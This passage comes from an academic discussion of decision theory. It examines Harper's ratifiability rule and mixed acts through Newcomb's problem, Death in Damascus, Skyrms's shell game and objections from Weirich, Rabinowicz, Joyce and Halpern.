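At the symposium, Seidenfeld argued against two-boxing and against Eells's metatickles, but he did not discuss ratifiability or mixed acts. One of his arguments still bears on Harper's definition, because it concerns outcomes that the agent is certain will never happen.

If the agent is sure that the predictor never errs, two of the four outcomes in Newcomb's problem have a probability of 0. These are taking one box and finding it empty, and taking both and getting $1,001,000. The remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Seidenfeld concluded that the agent is choosing between a sure million and a sure thousand, which doesn't require a theory of causation.

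He supported this by asking how much one would pay for a friend's winnings. Anyone certain that the predictor is infallible would pay up to $1,000,000 if the friend takes one box, but no more than $1,000 if the friend takes both. It seems odd to value taking one box a thousand times as highly as taking both when a friend is choosing, and then to take both oneself.

A causal theorist can accept both prices. A buyer has to estimate how much the friend won, and the friend's choice is excellent evidence about that. But someone who has paid a million dollars for the one-boxer's winnings can consistently believe that the friend passed up another $1,000, because the price is an estimate of what the friend won, not of how much the friend gained by choosing one way rather than the other.

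Jeffrey objected to the premise of the argument. In *Decision* he imagines the agent and the predictor each drawing a ticket marked "1" or "2" from the same urn. Their draws are certain to match only if all the tickets carry the same number. In that case, taking one box has the higher V until the moment of decision. Jeffrey granted that this makes sense in the abstract, but he found it very hard to believe as a real possibility, and he called perfect correlation a "bogus shortcut" to one-boxing.

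### Harper's game

Harper accepted the certainty and denied that the conclusion follows. His 1986 article makes the case with a two-player game. In each cell, the agent's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| A2 | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

The opponent does best with L against A1 and with R against A2. The agent is certain that the opponent will choose the best response to whatever he does, although the two choose independently. So P(L|A1) = 1 and P(R|A2) = 1, and

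V(A1) = 3

V(A2) = 2.

Evidential theory recommends A1, but A2 has a higher utility in both columns. If p is the agent's probability for L, then U(A1) = 3p and U(A2) = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p. U(A2) therefore exceeds U(A1) by 2 + 5p, which is positive whatever p is.

Harper preferred this game to the Prisoner's Dilemma because a conflict between V and U needs only the ordinary assumption that the opponent responds well, which strengthens his case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who makes the best response always defects, so defecting also maximizes V. V and U conflict there only under a further assumption, such as that the players are twins.

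If the agent assumes that he chooses A1, he is certain of L, so U_A1(A1) = 3 and U_A1(A2) = 10, which makes A1 unstable. If he assumes that he chooses A2, he is certain of R, so A2 is worth 2 to him and A1 is worth 0. Only A2 is therefore ratifiable, and A2 with R is the only pair of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's.

The agent is certain that the outcome worth 10 will not occur. By Seidenfeld's reasoning, the agent should cross out the 10, along with the 0, and choose between 3 and 2. Harper replied that certainty about the outcome is not enough to justify this. Crossing them out would require the chance of L to be 1 if the agent chose A1 and 0 if he chose A2, and independence rules that out. On the hypothesis that the opponent is sure to play L, choosing A2 would give the agent 10. The agent's certainty comes entirely from which hypothesis he would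 believe after each choice.

If the opponent saw the agent's move before replying, the agent's choice would determine the reply. A1 would then yield 3 and A2 would yield 2, so both theories would recommend A1. Skyrms mentions a result of Bernard Walliser's that links maximizing V to this kind of game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. In Harper's game, the evidential agent plays as though the opponent would see his move before replying.

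Harper also used the game to separate two ways of reasoning about what would happen "if I were to choose A1". In *backtracking*, the agent supposes the choice and also revises whatever led up to it, including the opponent's forecast, while in *non-backtracking* reasoning he changes the choice and leaves everything it doesn't influence as it was. Horgan had evaluated acts by backtracking, which here gives the same answer as V. Harper argued that game theory uses both, one after the other. The agent first assumes that he chooses A1 and backtracks to form his opinion about the opponent. He then keeps that opinion fixed while he asks what A2 would have paid.

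The reply carries over to Newcomb's problem if "infallible" means only that the agent is certain that the forecast is correct. Each chance hypothesis then still gives the million the same chance whichever act he chooses. On a stronger reading, which departs from the usual story, there is no chance of a mismatch whichever act he chooses. The choice and the contents of the box would then no longer be independent, U calculated with those chances would equal V, and Harper's own formula would favor taking one box.

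On the usual story, Harper is right that crossing out the cells is a mistake for anyone who wants to know what the other act would have yielded. An agent may be certain that he will get 3 from A1 and that he will get 2 if he turns out to have chosen A2. It does not follow that switching from A1 to A2 would have left him worse off.

An evidential theorist doesn't have to cross out any outcomes, though. V already gives the impossible ones no weight, and it favors A1 even when the whole table is kept. Harper's claim that evidential theory gets this game wrong relies on independence, dominance and the standard solution of the game. These matter to someone who thinks that a choice should depend on what each act would bring about with the states held fixed. Seidenfeld, who defended V, had no reason to accept that view. He could add that A1 with L gives the agent 3 and the opponent 10, while the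 solution Harper endorses gives the agent 2 and the opponent 10.

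## Mixed acts and the objections to Harper's rule

In Harper's game, the ratifiability test only confirms the choice already established by dominance. The test matters more when no act dominates, because the act with the highest U may then fail it. Harper's rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest U, where U is calculated from the agent's current beliefs, before he supposes that he has chosen anything.

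Harper calls the restriction to ratifiable acts radical because it can overrule the instruction to maximize U. If no act is ratifiable, the rule selects none. He regards such cases as "genuinely pathological" and is content to leave them unresolved. But neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, so without mixed acts his rule selects no act in the best-known problem of this kind.

### Tossing a coin for the city

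Suppose meeting Death is worth −100 and escaping him is worth 0. Tossing a fair coin to decide whether to stay or go then has an expected value of −50 wherever Death looks. If the man thinks that, given that he tosses the coin, Death is equally likely to look in either city, then staying, going and every mixture of the two also have an expected value of −50. No option beats the coin, so tossing it is ratifiable. If he thought Death was more likely to be in one city, choosing the other outright would have a higher expected value than tossing the coin.

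Harper defends using the coin by treating the problem as a zero-sum game. If a man gives staying a chance of 0.6, he should expect Death to look in Damascus, and if he gives it a chance of 0.4, he should expect Death to look in Aleppo. His expected utility is −60 in both cases. Death gains by preferring one city unless the coin is fair.

Harper says that the fair coin is still best when a visit to the man's mother adds 5 to both outcomes of staying. The payoffs are now −95 and 5 for staying, and 0 and −100 for going. The coin is worth

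0.5 × (−95) + 0.5 × 0 = −47.5 if Death looks in Damascus

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−100) = −47.5 if Death looks in Aleppo.

The coin therefore guarantees −47.5, as Harper claims, but that does not make tossing it ratifiable. Let q be the man's probability that Death looks in Damascus, given that he tosses the coin. Staying is worth 5 − 100q and going is worth 100q − 100. These are equal only when q = 0.525, and at any other probability one of them is worth more than tossing the coin.

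A fair coin leaves Death indifferent between the cities, so he may look in Damascus with a probability of 0.525. Game theory gives this number because it is the only probability at which the man has no reason to abandon the coin.

The man might instead average his beliefs conditional on each pure act. If he is certain that Death predicts pure acts correctly, then q, his probability that Death will be in Damascus, equals the chance he gives to staying. With a fair coin, q is 0.5, so staying is worth −45 and going is worth −50. Staying is therefore better than tossing the coin, which is worth −47.5. The ratifiable mixture gives staying a chance of 0.525 and is also worth −47.5. Harper also says that a man who kept recalculating would get stuck at 0.5 in both versions of the problem, but with averaged beliefs he would get stuck at 0.525 in the second. The error does little damage to Harper's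 argument, but the right mixture depends on how the man expects Death to respond to mixtures.

Harper used the same method on a harder example from Reed Richter. Two partners choose independently, and each expects the other to do whatever he does. Both receive the same payoff:

| | Partner chooses A1 | Partner chooses A2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 100 |
| A2 | 100 | −1000 |

Richter thought it obvious that one should choose A1 and avoid the risk of −1000. But A1 is unstable, because an agent who expects his partner to choose A1 would rather switch and get 100. Harper's answer is to choose A1 with probability 0.9244. If the partner adopts the same mixture, the expected utility is 16.8, more than the 10 from A1. V is also highest for this mixture, so an evidential theorist who could mix would choose it too, and the example would no longer distinguish evidential from causal decision theory.

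### The shell game

Skyrms devised a problem in which one pure act is ratifiable but nobody would want to choose it. A very good predictor has put money under three shells, and the agent keeps whatever is under the shell he picks. The amounts, in dollars, depend on the prediction:

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick shell 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick shell 2 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
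| Pick shell 3 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

An agent who assumes he picks shell 2 expects $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If he assumes he picks shell 3, he expects $20 there and $200 under shell 2. Only shell 1 is ratifiable, and he wins ten cents by picking it.

If the agent initially thinks the three predictions equally likely, U is about 3 cents for shell 1, $70 for shell 2 and $40 for shell 3. He would choose shell 2 if he simply maximized U, but Harper's rule forbids that choice and, if he cannot mix, requires him to choose shell 1.

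Now let him mix, and let his beliefs given a mixture be the averages of his beliefs given the pure acts. If he picks shell 2 with a chance of 2/3 and shell 3 with a chance of 1/3, then on that assumption

shell 2 is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 200 = 73.33

shell 3 is worth 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 20 = 73.33

and shell 1 is worth nothing. The mixture is therefore ratifiable. Its unconditional U is $60, compared with 3 cents for shell 1, so Harper's rule selects it. Weirich treats the predictor as a player who cares only about being right, and arrives at even chances for shells 2 and 3. The expected winnings are again $73.33.

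An agent following the rule can still choose shell 1, but only if he is almost certain from the start that the predictor expected him to pick it. Harper concluded that mixed acts make his restriction much less radical than it looks, because problems with this structure always contain a good ratifiable mixture if beliefs average in this way.

### Old beliefs or new ones

When several acts are ratifiable, Harper's rule tells the agent to choose among them using the beliefs he has before choosing. Weirich took these to be the agent's beliefs at the last moment of deliberation, and thought they were the wrong ones to use. His example was the Nice Demon, who pays 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2 if he predicted the act correctly.

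Both acts are ratifiable, and if the agent is 90% confident that the demon predicted act 1, that act has the higher U. Harper's rule therefore recommends act 1, which gives him 1, although he is certain that he will get 2 if he chooses act 2. Weirich argues that last-moment utilities are out of date as soon as the agent decides, because they ignore what he learns from deciding. Weirich grants that Harper's verdict may be plausible for people whose thinking takes time, but he assumes an ideal agent who thinks instantaneously.

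A causal theorist can resist this. When the agent chooses, he thinks that the demon has probably set up the reward for act 1 and that nothing he does now will change that. So he thinks act 2 would probably get him nothing.

The Popcorn Problem makes Harper's position more attractive, because under his rule the man stays in his seat. If the man compared the acts by the beliefs he would have after choosing each, he would go to the lobby, even though he is nearly certain that there is no popcorn. The version with the predicting manager has the same structure as the Nice Demon, so anyone who agrees with Weirich about the demon should also accept that the man should go to the lobby. Intuitions about the two cases probably differ because a wrong guess about the demon wins nothing, whereas a wasted trip to the lobby is a loss.

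### When the agent cannot mix

Weirich's other objection concerns agents who cannot randomize, perhaps because the world is deterministic or because somebody heavily penalizes randomizing. Harper's rule then selects no option in Death in Damascus and selects the ten cents in the shell game. Harper dismissed such cases as pathological, but Weirich held that some choices in them are intuitively rational and that a comprehensive rule should select those choices.

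His own rule relaxes the ratifiability test. Say that an alternative B *opposes* an act A if B looks better on the assumption that the agent chooses A, and no series of further switches leads from B back to A. Each switch must be to an act that looks at least as good, on the assumption that the agent chooses the previous one. The agent discards opposed acts and picks the one with the best prospects from the rest. To assess an act's prospects, he supposes the act, the disposition that would have led to it, and whatever that disposition would have caused, such as a prediction. With a reliable predictor, this amounts to comparing the payoffs for correctly predicted acts.

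In the shell game, shell 3 looks better if the agent picks shell 2, and shell 2 looks better if he picks shell 3. Switching to either one gives him a reason to switch back, so neither opposes the other. Shell 1 is ratifiable and therefore unopposed. The payoffs for correct predictions are $0.10, $10 and $20, so Weirich's rule recommends shell 3. In the version of Death in Damascus with the visit to the man's mother, the rule recommends staying, since −95 is better than −100.

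The rule always yields an answer when the number of options is finite. If an act is opposed, the agent moves to the act that opposes it. These moves never lead back to an act he has left, so he must eventually reach an unopposed one. Weirich (1988), in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, called Harper's proposal one of the most elegant but faulted it for requiring that mixed acts be freely available.

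This generality has a drawback. An agent who picks shell 3 is certain that $200 lies under shell 2 and that switching would gain him $180. Weirich considers it futile to pursue this gain because the agent would then have the same kind of reason to switch back. To a causal theorist, the money is already in place and the gain is real. Weirich notes that Eells had a contrary intuition about a similar problem.

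The *Back to ratificationism?* blog post describes a simpler alternative, which keeps Harper's test and then compares the ratifiable acts by the expected utility each has on the assumption that the agent chooses it. The post points out that rules of either kind often give no answer in the cases they were meant to solve.

Harper's rule can also make a choice depend on options that the agent would never take. In 1991, Harper and Eells published an article on ratifiability, game theory and the principle of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that removing an option the agent would reject anyway should not affect his choice among the others. Harper's rule violates this principle in the shell game without mixing. When all three shells are available, the rule selects shell 1. If shell 3 is removed, shell 2 becomes ratifiable, because no other shell would then offer more than its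 $10. An agent who thinks the two remaining predictions equally likely values shell 2 at $5 and shell 1 at five cents, so he chooses shell 2 instead. A defender of the rule could answer that shell 3 was relevant, because its presence gave an agent who picked shell 2 a reason to switch.

### What mixing requires

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects that adding mixed acts replaces the original decision problem with a different one. The man in the original story has two options and almost no chance of survival, but if he has a coin that Death cannot predict, he survives half the time. People often lack suitable chance devices, and a theory restricted to agents who have them is much less interesting.

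Harper anticipated the point about devices. He argued that a man stuck at even odds has become a chance device through his own reasoning. If something forces him to act, or he acts on a whim, he has an objective chance of one half of going to each city. But this assumes that chance settles real indecision. A predictor who knows the man well might foresee which city he will choose on a whim.

Skyrms had warned that the existence of ratifiable acts was a "delicate" question. Halpern answered it by proving that a ratifiable mixed act always exists in a finite problem that meets two conditions. Randomizing must cost nothing, so that the outcome of a mixed act in each state is just the corresponding mixture of the pure outcomes. It must also give the agent no evidence of its own. For a mixture M that chooses A with chance α and B otherwise, this means

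P(S|M) = αP(S|A) + (1 − α)P(S|B).

The proof resembles the standard one for equilibria in games. It matches each mixed act with the set of all acts that are best assuming the agent chooses that mixed act. The two conditions ensure that utilities change continuously with the chances. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some mixed act belongs to its own set, which is what it means to be ratifiable.

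Halpern shows why the second condition matters with an example in which a predictor puts $1,000 in either a red box or a blue one, always choosing the box it expects the agent to leave. If both conditions hold, only an even mixture is ratifiable. But suppose the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it foresees that the agent will randomize. An agent who assumes he will randomize then prefers to take the red box outright. If he assumes he will take red, he prefers blue, and if he assumes he will take blue, he prefers red. No option is ratifiable, so Harper's rule gives no recommendation, even though an agent who took red with a probability of 99.9% could expect $999.

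A penalty for randomizing causes similar trouble. Suppose that tossing the coin in the original Death in Damascus reduces the man's utility by 1. On the assumption that he tosses it, the coin is worth −51 and each city −50. The coin therefore fails the test, as does every other mixture, and the rule gives no advice about tossing the coin, even though doing so would still halve his risk of death. Halpern points out that randomizing takes mental effort, so he sees nothing pathological about including such a penalty.

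The value of tossing the coin also depends on what Death can foresee. Frank Arntzenius proposed in 2008 that deliberation should end in a mixed decision, so that a rational person never foresees regretting his choice. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, replies that this works only if the predictor foresees the chances but not the final act. If Death knows which city the man will end up in, tossing the coin is worth −100. But assuming he tosses it, the man still thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going directly to Aleppo looks worth −50. Tossing the coin is therefore unratifiable, and so is every other mixture.

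Harper explicitly assumed that Death cannot foresee how the coin lands, so his calculation is still correct. But Plommer takes the point of the tale to be that nobody can cheat Death, and Harper has no solution if Death can foresee how the coin lands.

### Choosing what one will regret

Some critics rejected the idea that a rational choice must be ratifiable at all. Rabinowicz (1985), in *Om ratifikationismen*, describes two travelers, X and Y, who want to meet but cannot communicate. Each must go left, straight or right. They meet if both go straight, where they pay a toll, or if one goes left and the other right. The left road is the more comfortable one. X's payoffs are:

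| | Y goes left | Y goes straight | Y goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X goes left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| X goes straight | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| X goes right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The travelers are psychological twins who have nearly always made the same choice in the past, usually left. Neither can randomize. Suppose X's probabilities for Y are 0.7 for left, 0.1 for straight and 0.2 for right. U is then 0.7 for going right, 0.3 for left and −0.4 for straight. But if X decides to go right, he will think that Y has probably gone right too, and will wish he had gone left. Only going straight is ratifiable, so Harper's rule recommends it even though it has the lowest U.

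Rabinowicz defends going right by appealing to X's current beliefs. X accepts that choosing right would give him good reason to believe that Y had gone right. But he currently expects Y to go left, and he knows that his choice cannot influence Y. He therefore regards the belief he would then have as justified but false, and sees no reason to base his decision on it.

Rabinowicz admitted that this argument was not conclusive, and at the time he still thought stability should count for something. In *Ratifiability and stability* (1988), he withdrew that concession and held that stability gives an agent no reason for or against an option. Harper considered the 1985 argument excellent and fair, but thought it relied on an example like the shell game. If X could randomize and was certain that Y would adopt the same mixture, going left with a chance of 0.55 and right otherwise would be ratifiable,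 with a value of 0.55. Rabinowicz had excluded this by stipulating that the travelers face punishment for randomizing or have a religion that forbids it.

Andy Egan revived the debate in 2007 with cases meant to refute both causal theory and the ratifiability requirement. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, discusses one in which an agent must decide whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing −30 and refraining 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but spoils their aim. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and everyone who shoots misses. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and everyone who shoots hits.

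At first, U for shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so causal theory seems to recommend it. But two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so shooting is worth about −17 on the assumption that the agent shoots, and about 8 on the assumption that he refrains. Neither act is ratifiable. Egan thought refraining was clearly right.

Joyce answers that causal theory does not tell the agent to act on his first calculation. Doing so would be like asking for another card in blackjack without looking at the one face down. The fact that he favors shooting is evidence that he has the lesion, so he must revise his beliefs and calculate again. He stops when his probability for the lesion reaches 0.25, where shooting and refraining are both worth 0. He may then shoot, refrain or toss a coin of any bias to decide.

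He knows that he will regret either pure act, but he doesn't yet know whether the regret will be warranted. If he shoots, he will become more confident that he has the lesion, and he does not now share that confidence. Joyce adds that U already takes such regrets into account, because the unconditional utility of an act B is an average of its conditional utilities:

U(B) = Σ P(agent decides on A) U_A(B),

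where the sum runs over all the acts he might decide on. Penalizing an act again for being unratifiable would count the same consideration twice. Halpern sides with Joyce on this.

The disagreement is over whether the man in Damascus has to toss the coin. When he thinks Death is equally likely to look in either city, both cities and the coin are worth −50, and Joyce permits any of them. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, finds the same oddity in game theory, where an agent who settles on a mixed act often has good reason to choose it but equally good reason to choose its rivals. He is unsure how to resolve this, and suggests that a correct theory might count several choices as equally rational.

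Men who toss the coin survive half the time, while men who simply pick a city almost always die, and this is surely why the coin seems sensible. But that comparison is between values of V, −50 for the coin and −99 for either city, and a causal theorist who isn't persuaded to one-box by the one-boxers' millions cannot easily appeal to it. The coin does guarantee −50 wherever Death looks, which might attract a cautious man, but maximizing expected utility gives no extra weight to a guarantee. To require the coin, Harper needs the principle that a rational commitment must not provide evidence against itself, which Rabinowicz and Joyce deny.
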